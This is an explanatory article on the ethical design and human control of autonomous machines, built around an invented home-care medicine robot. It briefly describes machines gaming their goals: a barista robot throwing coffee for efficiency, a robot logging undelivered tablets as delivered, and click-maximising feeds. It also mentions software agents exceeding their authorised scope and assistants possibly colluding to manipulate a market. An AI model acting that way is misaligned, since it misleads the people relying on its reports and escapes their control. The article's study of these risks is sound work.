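# Ethical design and control of autonomous machines

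## Autonomous machines and the people responsible for them

An autonomous machine is a physical machine that senses, chooses and acts for some period without a human command for each action. Driverless taxis, warehouse carts, survey drones and some care robots fit this description. A remotely operated crane does not, because a person commands each movement, and neither does a chatbot, because it is only software. The ethics of these machines is a practical subject because engineers and their employers have to settle how a machine should decide when people's interests conflict, how people keep control of it, and who is responsible when it does harm.

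In an invented example, a home-care company runs 200 robots that each deliver medicine four times a day. When a robot's software finds no acceptable next step, it sends a request for help to a remote centre, where a person looks at the camera picture and replies. Each request takes three minutes. Each robot sends one every two hours on average, so the centre receives about 100 an hour. If the robots run day and night, each one sends twelve requests a day while delivering four doses, so human help is a routine part of the service.

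### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers use "autonomy" in a modest sense. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it as the ability to "perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The degree of autonomy depends on how well the machine makes decisions and how little it needs people. A manipulator that a person controls remotely counts only as a "robotic device". The word "intended" in the definition means that somebody other than the machine has chosen the task.

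Philosophers use "autonomy" to mean self-government, the capacity to reflect on one's own aims and to adopt or reject them for reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* makes a related distinction between "thin" and "thick" agents. A thin agent merely does something, while a thick agent knows about the world, controls its actions, acts on reasons and can suffer or feel joy. Only a thick agent can take blame and praise. A robot that brings a resident medicine on a timetable is a thin agent, because it did not choose the timetable and cannot question it. The resident is autonomous in the philosophers' sense, so it is harder to decide what the robot should do when the resident refuses a dose than when a doorway is blocked.

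*J3016* (2018), a guide to the vocabulary of driving automation from the engineers' association SAE International, advised against calling vehicles autonomous. One reason is that "autonomous" in the legal sense means self-governing, while even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users. Another is that the word hides a vehicle's dependence on outside communication. SAE calls a vehicle "cooperative" if it needs such communication for important functions, and by that standard the medicine robot, with its twelve requests a day, is cooperative too. The word "autonomous" is still popular, and it does little harm as long as nobody takes "acts without step-by-step commands" to mean "is answerable for what it does". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard view, now under some pressure, that robots have no moral obligations of their own, which would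 leave those obligations with people.

### Sensing, planning, acting and stopping

An autonomous machine works in a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, software builds a model of them, a planner selects an action, and motors or other actuators carry it out. The loop usually repeats many times a second. In a hallway, the medicine robot's cameras might pick up a shape ahead, which the software labels as a person. The planner compares waiting with passing on the left, and the wheels turn. An error early in the loop affects every later step. If the software labels the person as a coat stand, even a faultless planner will send the robot too close.

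The loop covers less than people tend to assume. The current edition of *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) separates the "dynamic driving task" from the strategic part of driving, which includes trip scheduling and the choice of destination. The dynamic task includes steering, controlling speed, watching for objects, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The medicine robot's work divides in the same way. The robot selects a path through the flat, but a doctor and the care company have already decided who gets which medicine and when.

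A machine's operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks that it is designed and approved for. For a car function, it can include road types, weather, light, geographical limits and the presence of lane markings. SAE International explains that a function has one domain made up of many variables, and that it works as designed only when every variable is within bounds. A robot built for well-lit, single-floor flats with a working network link is outside its domain during a power cut, even in a flat where it has often made deliveries.

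When a machine cannot continue safely, it should enter a fallback state. Car engineers call this a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on the failure, a car may stop in its lane, pull out of traffic before stopping, or return to its depot. Stopping suits cars because most of the danger comes from their motion. A medicine robot that stops will not run into anyone, but it also leaves the medicine undelivered. Its fallback state must therefore also include at least a message to a person who can bring the medicine another way.

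With a human *in* the loop, a machine acts only after a person has started or approved the action. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can abort the action. With a human *out of* the loop, no person takes part. These labels are familiar from the debate about autonomous weapons, but they also apply to single functions of ordinary machines. The medicine robot might travel along a hallway with nobody watching but wait for a person's approval before it pushes open a half-closed bathroom door. The label alone is not enough to judge the quality of control. Meaningful human control requires that the machine respond to the relevant human reasons and that someone can trace its actions to a person who understands them, and having a person watch a screen does not guarantee either.

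### What the driving levels describe

The best-known scale of machine autonomy, the SAE's six levels, sorts driving functions by how they divide the work between the system and the person.

| Level | What the engaged function does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
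| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises and takes over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving in its operating domain; requests help in good time | Need not supervise, but must respond to a request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in its operating domain; reaches the fallback state by itself | Need not respond, and need not be in the vehicle |
| 5 | As level 4, in all road conditions that a driver could manage | As level 4 |

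The main difference between levels 3 and 4 is who handles the fallback. A level 3 function keeps driving for at least several seconds after it issues a request to take over, and then it relies on the person. Some level 3 functions can pull over by themselves when there is a free shoulder. ISO and SAE International point out that this does not make them level 4, because a level 4 function must be able to handle the fallback in every case within its domain.

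According to Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the same terms, the levels "describe features in vehicles rather than the vehicles themselves", so the common phrase "a level 4 car" is a mistake. The driver's duties change with the function in use. One car could keep its distance on the motorway with a level 1 function, crawl through a traffic jam with a level 3 function and, with nobody inside, find a parking space with a level 4 function.

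A higher automation level does not mean a more capable machine. Airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades, on fixed tracks behind physical barriers. SAE International notes that a level 3 function that can handle mixed traffic in bad weather is much harder to engineer, so an accurate description has to give both the level and the operating domain. The manufacturer determines both, and therefore also what the person is supposed to do. The levels describe only this expected role, so a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. The level does not show whether ordinary people can fulfil the role the manufacturer has given them.

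The scale covers only road vehicles, but its way of describing automation can be applied to other machines. For the medicine robot, one would describe each function separately, because travelling to the bedroom, recognising the resident and handing over a tablet may differ in their domain, how they can fail and who takes over when they do.

### Two hard moments and six roles

Most of the robot's day raises no ethical difficulty. Two moments do.

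In the first, the resident refuses a dose. The robot could leave, offer the medicine again later, or report the refusal to the remote centre, a nurse or the family. An adult may generally refuse treatment, and telling a daughter may be an intrusion. But the refusal may come from confusion, and for some medicines a missed dose is dangerous. The resident may also have a good reason that no sensor detects, such as having already taken the tablet.

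In the second case, the battery runs low just when a dose is due. If the robot goes to its charger, the medicine arrives late. If it sets out with the medicine, it may stop halfway, perhaps blocking a doorway the resident needs, with too little power left to send a message.

Who could do something about these moments depends on what each person knows and what each can change.

| Role | In the example | Can know | Can change |
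|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Engineers who select sensors and write the planner | How the loop works and where it failed in trials; little about any particular home | The hardware, the software and the options open to the robot |
| Manufacturer | The firm that sells the robot under its name | Test results, and fault reports from all customers | The operating domain, the instructions, updates, whether to sell at all |
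| Deploying organisation | The home-care company | Its residents, staff, timetable and incidents | Which homes get a robot, when it charges, how many people staff the centre |
| Supervisor | The person at the remote centre | What the camera and status display show during a request | The reply to this request; a stop; a call to a human carer |
| User | The resident | Their own wishes, symptoms and habits; little about the software | Whether to take the dose, and whether to keep the robot |
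| Bystander | A visiting grandchild or a neighbour | Only what they see the robot do | Very little, unless they can find and use a stop button |

The people who can change the machine are at the opposite end of this table from those who know the particular case. By the time a low-battery request reaches the supervisor, it is too late for the useful decisions. The designer could have reserved charge for one delivery, and the company could have scheduled charging before each dose. The supervisor can only send a carer or let the robot attempt the delivery and risk running out of charge. When a resident refuses, the resident has the decisive knowledge, but the designer determined, perhaps two years earlier, whether the robot could accept that information.

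Legal roles do not match these six exactly. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, a manufacturer is whoever makes a product, or has others design or make it, and markets it under its own name. A firm that builds machines for its own use also counts. The designer may be a contractor the buyer never hears of. The regulation's "economic operators" are the manufacturer, its authorised representative, the importer and the distributor, but not a care company that only runs the robots. A nurse who loads the drawer at work is a "professional user", but the resident is not. The manufacturer informs all of them largely through the instructions for use, which must cover the intended use and the necessary precautions.

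A company's role can also change. The European Union defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs new protective measures. HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communication equipment, reads the regulation to mean that a customer who combines machines into a system with new or heightened hazards becomes the manufacturer of the whole system. A care company that bolts a lifting arm onto its medicine robots may likewise count as the manufacturer of the modified robots.

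The deploying organisation often does more than the word "user" suggests. For driverless vehicles, ISO and SAE International list the tasks of running a fleet: checking that each vehicle is ready, putting it into service, authorising trips, arranging remote help, dealing with police and emergency services, and making repairs. Several firms may share these tasks, and each then needs to know which are its own. European machinery law now provides for a supervisor as well. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a notice from CEMA, the farm machinery industry's association, lists the possibility of having a supervisor and a matching supervisory function among the law's new requirements for autonomous mobile machinery. HMS Networks adds that the supervisor must be able to receive information about the machine remotely.

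### Where the field came from

The first famous rules for robots appeared in fiction. Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) introduced three laws: a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. The laws fail in the story, and a robot runs in circles between a casually given order and a danger to itself. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, known for founding cybernetics, treated the control of machines as an engineering problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) discussed learning machines, which may baffle their programmers with unforeseen strategies. He described a war-game machine whose rules for victory differ from what its country wants, and which might win "on points at the cost of every interest we have at heart" (quoted in the forum post *Norbert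 Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*). In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said the danger lay in people's "intellectual laziness" about what one can leave to machines. An academic field formed only in the 2000s. The roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio probably coined the word "roboethics", and the first international symposium under that name met in 2004. A year later researchers held a symposium on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines take ethical considerations into account in their own choices. Machine ethics differs from value alignment, which tries to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ethics of AI and robotics is still very young and probably lacks a settled scope, method and set of canonical works.

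### The order of the work

Work on a machine like the medicine robot follows a rough order, because each step limits what the next can change. It helps to start by separating the problems specific to moving machines from those of AI safety research in general. Before design begins, the team looks for ethical risks, such as the refused dose. It then chooses which decisions to leave to people and programs the machine with rules and trade-offs for the rest. Robots that run on learned models (neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into plans or movements) need further constraints, because no programmer wrote their behaviour line by line. The robot is then tested and approved for a stated use, and the team designs a supervision service that people can staff at 100 requests an hour. Once the robots are in people's homes, the company has to record failures, investigate them and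 correct their causes. The last step is to decide who answers for harm, using the test records, instructions and logs from the earlier steps.

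## How the field differs from general AI safety research

General AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems of every kind from causing serious harm, including systems that do not exist yet. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would surpass them. Work on autonomous machines starts with a particular machine in a particular place. Designers of the medicine robot have to deal with refused doses and flat batteries whether or not anyone ever builds an AGI. For years the people in the two fields hardly knew each other. An early attempt to bring them together at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in Garrison, New York, produced a detailed account of what divides them.

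### The Hastings Center workshops

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, invited leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico, mainly to discuss the safety of AGI. During the meeting Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million for AI safety research. Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist and co-author of *Moral Machines*, was one of the few people there from outside AI research. In *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, he reports being struck by how few participants worked on machine ethics, engineering ethics or resilience engineering, which designs systems to recover from failures. In a later panel discussion, the Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he added to this list accident investigators, test pilots and specialists in how human operators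 work with automated systems. A company that runs 200 medicine robots needs most of these experts before it needs a theory of superintelligence.

Wallach suggested a joint project to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They wrote a proposal with Bart Selman of Cornell, and the legal scholar Gary Marchant joined as the fourth co-chair. They argued that researchers were overlooking gaps and duplicating work because they did not know what others were doing. The Future of Life Institute's record of the 2015 grant, *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines*, lists the amount as $180,000.

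The Hastings Center held three workshops, each with 20 to 25 people. Wallach writes in his introduction to the final report that they began in fall 2015, but Russell, in an essay in the same report, dates the first to April 2016, and Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach*, dates it to 24 to 26 April. The earlier date may refer to the start of the project. The second workshop was scheduled for 30 October to 1 November 2016. The third took place in spring 2018, in April according to Wallach's (2016) slides, *Silo-Busting*.

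Four themes recurred in the discussions: how to get separate disciplines to work together, how machine ethics relates to value alignment, whether work on present systems helps with AGI safety, and how to govern a technology that changes faster than the law. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who attended all three workshops, told the Carnegie Council panel that it was people outside AI research who raised the problem of bias in AI systems. Yet even the mixed group at the first workshop paid little or no attention to bias or the transparency of algorithms, both of which became central concerns within two years.

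The final report made three recommendations. One was that universities should train scholars who combine AI with social science and ethics, and funders should back many approaches to making machines sensitive to human values, in the hope that some would work. Another was to study AI's effects thoroughly, one sector at a time, starting with health care, because working groups on general topics such as fairness may overlook nurses, patients and hospital managers. The most ambitious was an International Congress for the Governance of AI, which was to meet by November 2019 and begin creating a body to monitor AI development and find gaps in its oversight.

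Wallach had suggested holding the congress in 2020 or 2021, but the workshop participants unanimously rejected that as too slow. The organisers scheduled it for 16 to 18 April 2020 at the National Museum in Prague, according to GoodAI's *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020), but cancelled it six weeks beforehand because of the pandemic. Two online sessions replaced it, in March and on 13 April 2021, according to Digital Watch's *The International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI)*.

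The initiative ended that year. Its main product was a proposal for a Global Governance Network for AI, and the organisers of ICGAI write that they never expected the congress itself to govern AI. The Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) later proposed a global AI observatory. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United Nations' own forum on AI was making progress by the summer of 2026. The recommendation therefore contributed to a longer debate, but the body it called for was not created.

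### Machine ethics and value alignment

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who took part in the workshops, compared the two approaches in an essay for Wallach's report. She illustrates their common starting point with a robot barista whose task is to find ever more efficient ways to get coffee to customers. It works well until it discovers that the most efficient way is to throw the hot coffee in their faces. Whoever set the goal also wanted the customers to be unhurt and holding a cup, but thought this too obvious to mention. Any goal that people can specify for a machine is a narrow stand-in for what they want. This difference becomes dangerous when the machine can find strategies that nobody has shown it and has motors to carry them out.

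An alignment researcher would have a robot barista learn what people want by watching what they do, while a machine ethicist would give it some ability to reason about right and wrong. An aligned machine could be amoral in its reasoning, as long as its goals kept matching human values. Many machine ethicists believe some built-in moral reasoning may be the only reliable way to make a machine safe.

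Vallor first compares the concepts that alignment researchers and ethicists use. Alignment researchers speak of preferences, rewards and utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is. These terms have no moral content and would describe a thief's aims equally well. Ethicists doubt that such numbers can express dignity, justice or autonomy, because the weight of each value changes with the situation. Societies let adults take many risks, since otherwise anyone could be confined for their own safety, yet they also make people wear seat belts. People can give reasons for both judgments, but no fixed rule produces them.

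Alignment researchers reply that a machine which locks people up to protect them has misread their preferences, and that alignment research exists to prevent such mistakes. The ethicists answer that reading preferences correctly is not enough, because what people want now, or wanted in the past, is not always what ought to happen. In the example of the refused dose, the robot may be right that the resident does not want the tablet, but a nurse would still need to find out whether the resident understands the consequences of refusing it.

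The two sides also favour different methods. Alignment researchers tend to use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes what people do and infers the goals that would explain it. Much human behaviour is neither safe nor ethical, so somebody must choose carefully whom the system observes. Vallor also objects that a machine which learns only the pattern of good behaviour misses the reasons for it, and so cannot explain its intentions, account for an outcome, negotiate a conflict of values or learn from a moral mistake.

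Some machine ethicists have relied on explicit rules instead, and Vallor is just as critical of those. A rule against lying needs an exception for lying to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding, and nobody can list every exception in advance. A machine whose rules conflict may freeze or choose arbitrarily. Many researchers therefore propose hybrids of rules and learning. Defenders of alignment reply that hybrids are unnecessary if learning from behaviour works. Hybrids may also be dangerous, because a machine with its own ethical intelligence could change its thinking in ways that diverge from human morality.

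The division over practical priorities is mostly about AGI. Many alignment researchers think that even a 1% chance of AGI justifies urgent work, just as a 1% chance of a massive asteroid strike would. Many machine ethicists doubt that AGI is coming and fear that talk of it diverts money and attention from the task-specific systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "distraction argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They pair it with engineers' complaint that ethicists' calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system. Participants in the second workshop also disagreed about whether anyone could solve value alignment. Wallach told Kumar that philosophers and social scientists tended to overplay the difficulties and computer scientists to underplay them.

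Vallor finds no inherent conflict between the two programmes. Learning methods could make rule-based machines less brittle, and ethicists could help alignment researchers write better reward functions. She also wants both groups to jointly warn policymakers against automating safety-critical systems too early.

A safety engineer would instead solve the barista problem by restricting what the machine can physically do. An arm too weak to throw a cup, or a machine that pours only when the cup is on the counter, removes the danger without any theory of values. Machine ethics and value alignment both try to improve the machine's choices, but much of the practical work on autonomous machines consists of limiting the damage a bad choice can do.

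### Provably beneficial AI

In his essay in Wallach's report, Russell traces the barista problem to how AI researchers have defined intelligence. They have considered a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people have to supply them, and Russell thinks people will inevitably get them wrong. He proposes instead to call a machine beneficial to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives.

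His research group built this idea into a model called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine play a game. The person acts roughly according to their own preferences. The machine's only objective is to satisfy those preferences, which its program treats as uncertain.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the uncertainty matters. The medicine robot is at the bedroom door while the resident has a visitor, and its software estimates an 80% chance that the resident wants it to come in. Going in gains 10 points if the robot is welcome and loses 20 if it is not, so going in without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. Staying outside is worth 0. If the robot asks first and the resident answers truthfully, it goes in only when it is welcome, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average. Asking is therefore the best choice as long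 as bothering the resident with the question loses less than 4 points. If the software treated the welcome as certain, it would calculate no gain from asking.

Russell reports that the best strategies for machines in his model are deferential, meaning that the machines ask permission, act cautiously when guidance is unclear and let people switch them off. The benefit is provable in the sense that, under certain assumptions, the machine has a positive expected value for the person.

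Those assumptions can fail for a home-care robot. A resident who refuses a dose out of confusion is not acting on their own preferences, so a robot that defers to the refusal may do harm. Russell recognises the general difficulty, writing that a machine that sees a chess player blunder should not conclude that the player wants to lose. People may also disagree with one another, as a resident, a daughter and a nurse might, and a machine could satisfy people's preferences by changing them. The plans for a digital assistant at the third workshop included weighing the harm from a mistake against the burden of asking the user. When the medicine robot asks the remote centre, it takes three minutes of a supervisor's time.

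Russell also answers the objection that an aligned machine has no moral reasons. He imagines two people who each give a dollar to a homeless mother, one by reflex and the other after sympathetic thought. One might value the second gift more. But he argues that if the givers were machines without subjective experience, their internal processing would have no moral importance as long as the consequences were identical.

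This is a good argument against praising a machine for its reasoning, but a weaker argument that the reasoning is irrelevant to control. Nobody can check all the consequences in advance. Two medicine robots may behave identically through a month of trials and then differ the first time a resident refuses a dose. Investigators will want a record of what led each robot to act as it did.

### How far apart the communities work

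Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then classified the authors by the keywords in their papers and examined who had written with whom. Among people with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Because the two communities are similar in size, about half would have done so if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

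The 83.1% figure probably exaggerates the divide, because it seems to omit the people who connect the two fields. About 51% of these authors are "mixed", meaning their papers match keywords from both lists. Excluding every tie to a mixed author, the percentages for the separate communities, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, combine to give 83.1%.

Roytburg and Miller also measured the share of author pairs connected by a chain of up to five co-authorships. The share was 16.9% for pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were random. It was even lower for pairs of ethics authors, at 15.0%, so part of the distance between the two communities comes from the loose connections among ethics authors. With chains of up to seven co-authorships, the difference between pairs within a community and pairs across the two was no longer statistically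 significant.

The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between the two communities depends on a handful of people. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the share was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration reflects the shape of the whole network.

None of the twelve conferences specialises in robotics, so the study gives only indirect evidence about people who work on physical machines. The subject also fits awkwardly into the study's division between ethics and safety. The keyword lists put "machine ethics" and "meaningful human control" under ethics, and "autonomous systems" and "fail-safe" under safety, so a paper about meaningful human control of autonomous systems would count as mixed.

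### Where the boundary holds

The best reason for treating autonomous machines as a separate subject is that people can restrict where the machines work. Vallor describes "boundedly moral contexts", in which designers can foresee the problems a machine will meet and program a suitable response to each. One of her examples is a care robot that must choose between delivering medicine on time and stopping to recharge. In the same report, Selman and his colleague Carla Gomes place self-driving cars in a fairly well-understood branch of engineering. Developers can test the cars with a human co-driver, mathematically verify parts of their behaviour, and add backup systems.

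They contrast such machines with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human but may have weaknesses that nobody has found. They suspect this partly because carefully constructed images can fool the neural networks used for computer vision. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because self-driving cars also depend on computer vision.

Autonomous machines can already injure people, so investigators can study actual accidents, while much of the argument about AGI concerns events that have not happened. The company that puts a machine into service must comply with product law and, on public roads, with traffic law. In 2018 Russell thought regulation made sense only for specific uses of AI, such as self-driving cars, because nobody yet knew what broader rules should contain. He contrasted drug companies, which must prove that a product is safe, with software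 companies, which could release an update to billions of people without outside review. Legislators have since begun to write rules for AI in general, so the difference in regulation has narrowed.

Both fields face the difficulty of specifying goals. Suppose the home-care company scores its robots by the number of doses they hand over on time. Software tuned to that score might pester a resident who has already refused, or put the tablet on a table and record it as delivered. Similarly, Russell blames systems designed to maximise clicks on social media for pushing users towards extreme views, which made their clicks easier to predict. Engineers who choose how to score a robot can learn from alignment research even if they have no interest in AGI.

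The boundary also depends on machines remaining narrow. Vallor expected most artificial agents to stay single-purpose for another decade or two, but some robots now run on general AI models and can attempt tasks their designers never listed. Some software also raises the problems of an autonomous machine, even though it has no body. The third Hastings workshop used a digital assistant as its case study, and participants worried that it might misuse its owner's credit card or join other assistants in manipulating a market. In several cases in 2026, software agents exceeded their authorised scope, much as a robot might leave its operating domain. Setting limits, watching for breaches and finding their causes is similar work for software and robots, although a robot that breaches its limits can also physically injure someone.

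## Finding the ethical risks before design begins

A team can remove an ethical risk most easily before it has designed anything, but that is also when it knows least about how people will use the machine. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a young technology but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, factories, contracts and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

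Before design begins, the home-care company can choose any sensor it likes, but it cannot know whether residents will come to treat the medicine robot as a companion. Two years later it may know, but by then it owns 200 robots and has let go the carers who used to bring the medicine, so changing or withdrawing the robots would be harder.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can notice early and undo cheaply. The company could rent five robots for three months, mount the camera so that a technician can swap it, and keep its carers until the trial ends. It can also use several existing methods to look harder for foreseeable effects.

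### Responsible innovation

Responsible innovation means steering a technology during its development by anticipating its effects, involving the people affected and changing course in response. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, divides it into four parts: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

Anticipation is a systematic search for what might happen, including things that nobody intends. A robotics team might describe a day in several homes, such as one with a deaf resident, one with a dog, and one where a relative wants to watch the resident through the camera. Reflexivity means the team examines its own assumptions and interests. Engineers may assume that an untaken pill is a failed delivery, while the resident sees it as a decision. The team can write down such assumptions, note who profits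 if robots replace visits, and ask an outsider to challenge the list.

Inclusion means involving people other than the paying customer, in this case residents, families and night-shift carers, as well as people who would never want the robot in their home. Responsiveness is the ability to change the design, or to stop, because of what the team has learned. Without it, the team documents its findings but doesn't act on them. Responsiveness requires a person with the authority and budget to make changes, and fixed dates at which work halts until the open questions are answered.

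The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, turned similar ideas into a framework called AREA, for "anticipate, reflect, engage, act". It had also helped to produce the Principles of Robotics, which a group of experts drafted at a workshop in 2010. Asimov's laws give orders to robots, whereas these five principles address the people who design, sell and use them:

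1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. People, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots should not exploit vulnerable users through deception, and it should be plain that they are machines.
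5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

The fourth principle would rule out a medicine robot that tells a lonely resident it has missed her. But the principles don't include a way to find less obvious deceptions or check that a remedy works, so a team also needs a procedure.

### Starting from the care practice

Value-sensitive design, which dates from the 1990s, combines conceptual work on the values at stake, empirical work with the people affected, and technical work on the product. In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) report that it has produced over 200 case studies but complain that it offers no process a company could follow consistently. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) report another criticism that, without an ethical theory, the method may simply collect people's preferences.

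The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe adapted value-sensitive design to care robots in *Designing Robots for Care* (2013), using care ethics as the ethical theory. Her method begins with how carers in a particular place perform a practice, such as lifting a patient. The design team describes who takes part and what the practice achieves besides its obvious task. It then asks how a robot would affect four elements of good care: attention to a person's needs, responsibility for meeting them, competence, and attention to how the person responds. Lifting a patient also involves touch and eye contact, which help to build trust. The nurse loses this contact if a robot lifts the patient by itself, but keeps it if she does the lifting in a powered suit.

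A carer who brings a tablet at eight in the evening also watches the resident swallow it. She may notice a bruise or an untouched lunch, and she may be the only visitor that day. The medicine robot only delivers the tablet. If the company then cancels the carer's visit, the rest of the practice is lost, though nobody decided to give it up. A team that starts from the practice might therefore propose robots for two of the four daily doses and a carer for the other two.

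### Listing and reducing hazards with BS 8611

BS 8611 is a guide, not a code of practice, from the British Standards Institution (BSI) that extends ordinary risk assessment to ethical harm. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, call it almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. An ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being", and an ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. An ethical risk combines how likely the harm is with how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

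The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards and risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, loss of privacy, addiction and loss of employment. BSI revised the guide in 2023 because new types of robots had brought new ethical hazards.

Separate standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots, cover physical safety, but physical and ethical risks overlap. The trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* points out that most physical hazards can also cause fear and stress. A robot that drives fast past a frail resident may do psychological harm even if it never touches her.

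The team first goes through the listed hazards and adds any that are specific to its machine. It judges how likely and serious each one is, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and looks for a way to remove or reduce it. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) then deals with verifying that the remedies work and with the information that users need. Winfield and Winkle stress that the team should repeat the assessment throughout the product's life.

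The table applies this to the medicine robot, with invented ratings. Likelihood is high if the team expects the problem in most homes within a year, medium if in some homes, and low if in hardly any. Severity is high if the harm could seriously damage someone's health or control over their own life, and medium if it causes distress that the company can put right.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Remedy |
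|---|---|---|---|
| Deception: the resident thinks a nurse is always watching through the camera, and does not call for help after a fall | Medium | High | A light and a spoken notice show when a person is connected; staff explain the limits at installation and again each month |
| Dependence: the resident stops keeping track of their own medicines and cannot manage when the robot fails | Medium | Medium | A printed timetable and a spare day's supply; residents who can manage a dose alone keep doing so |
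| Loss of privacy: supervisors see residents undressed, or see their visitors | High | Medium | The supervisor first sees only outlines; the full picture requires the resident's consent, except in an emergency |
| Pressure: the robot repeats its offer until the resident gives in | Medium | High | The robot accepts the first refusal; a nurse decides whether to follow it up |
| Lost observation: nobody notices that the resident is losing weight or becoming confused | High | High | A carer visits every day, and the company may not cancel these visits to save money |

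The privacy rating follows from the robot's requests for help. At twelve three-minute requests a day, a stranger looks into every home for 36 minutes a day. Sending only outlines would reduce the intrusion but make it harder for the supervisor to see that a resident is confused. The team therefore also has to check whether each remedy creates new risks.

Most of the remedy for lost observation lies outside the robot. An engineering team working alone might leave this hazard out because it has no technical solution, even though it has the worst ratings in the table. The company's management therefore has to take part in the assessment.

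### From values to requirements with IEEE 7000

BS 8611 starts from possible harms, while IEEE 7000-2021, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, starts from what people value, including the good a machine could do. IEEE 7000-2021 is also an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). One of its examples of a suitable product is a care robot for a nursing home. The standard is less useful for a general-purpose camera or chip, because nobody knows where customers will use the product.

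The team begins by describing how the machine will operate and in what setting. A specialist called a value lead then helps the team and a wide group of stakeholders, meaning people with an interest in the machine, to discuss three questions drawn from moral philosophy. In Spiekermann and Winkler's account, the team asks about the planned system:

- What values would it affect, for better or worse, if people used it on a large scale? (utilitarianism)
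- What would its use on a large scale do to people's character in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which personal principles or priorities does it affect that the team wants to preserve in society? (duty ethics)

If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the team adds a question based on it. For the medicine robot, the team might find through the question about character that carers could get used to treating a refusal as a technical fault.

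The team sorts the answers into core values, such as privacy, and the more specific qualities that support or undermine them, such as informed consent. People rarely mention every important aspect of a value, so the team fills the gaps from law and philosophy. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. They have to consider whether the organisation is using people merely as a means, whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking, and whether the ranking respects existing ethical guidelines. A value that the law protects may move up the list even if stakeholders placed it low.

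The team turns each pair of a core value and a quality into an "ethical value requirement" and enters it in a numbered list called the value register. The team then asks what could prevent the machine from meeting the requirement, and chooses a control against each threat, which may be a technical feature or a rule for the organisation. In high-risk cases the team also estimates the likelihood and possible damage of each threat, and records the risk that remains.

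The next table follows one concern, that the resident may refuse a dose, through this process. The entries are invented.

| Step | Entry for the medicine robot |
|---|---|
| A resident's remark | "If I say no, I don't want to argue with a machine." |
| Core value | Autonomy |
| Quality | A refusal takes effect at once |
| Ethical value requirement | Residents can refuse any dose in their own words, the robot accepts the first refusal, and a nurse learns of any refusal that could be dangerous |
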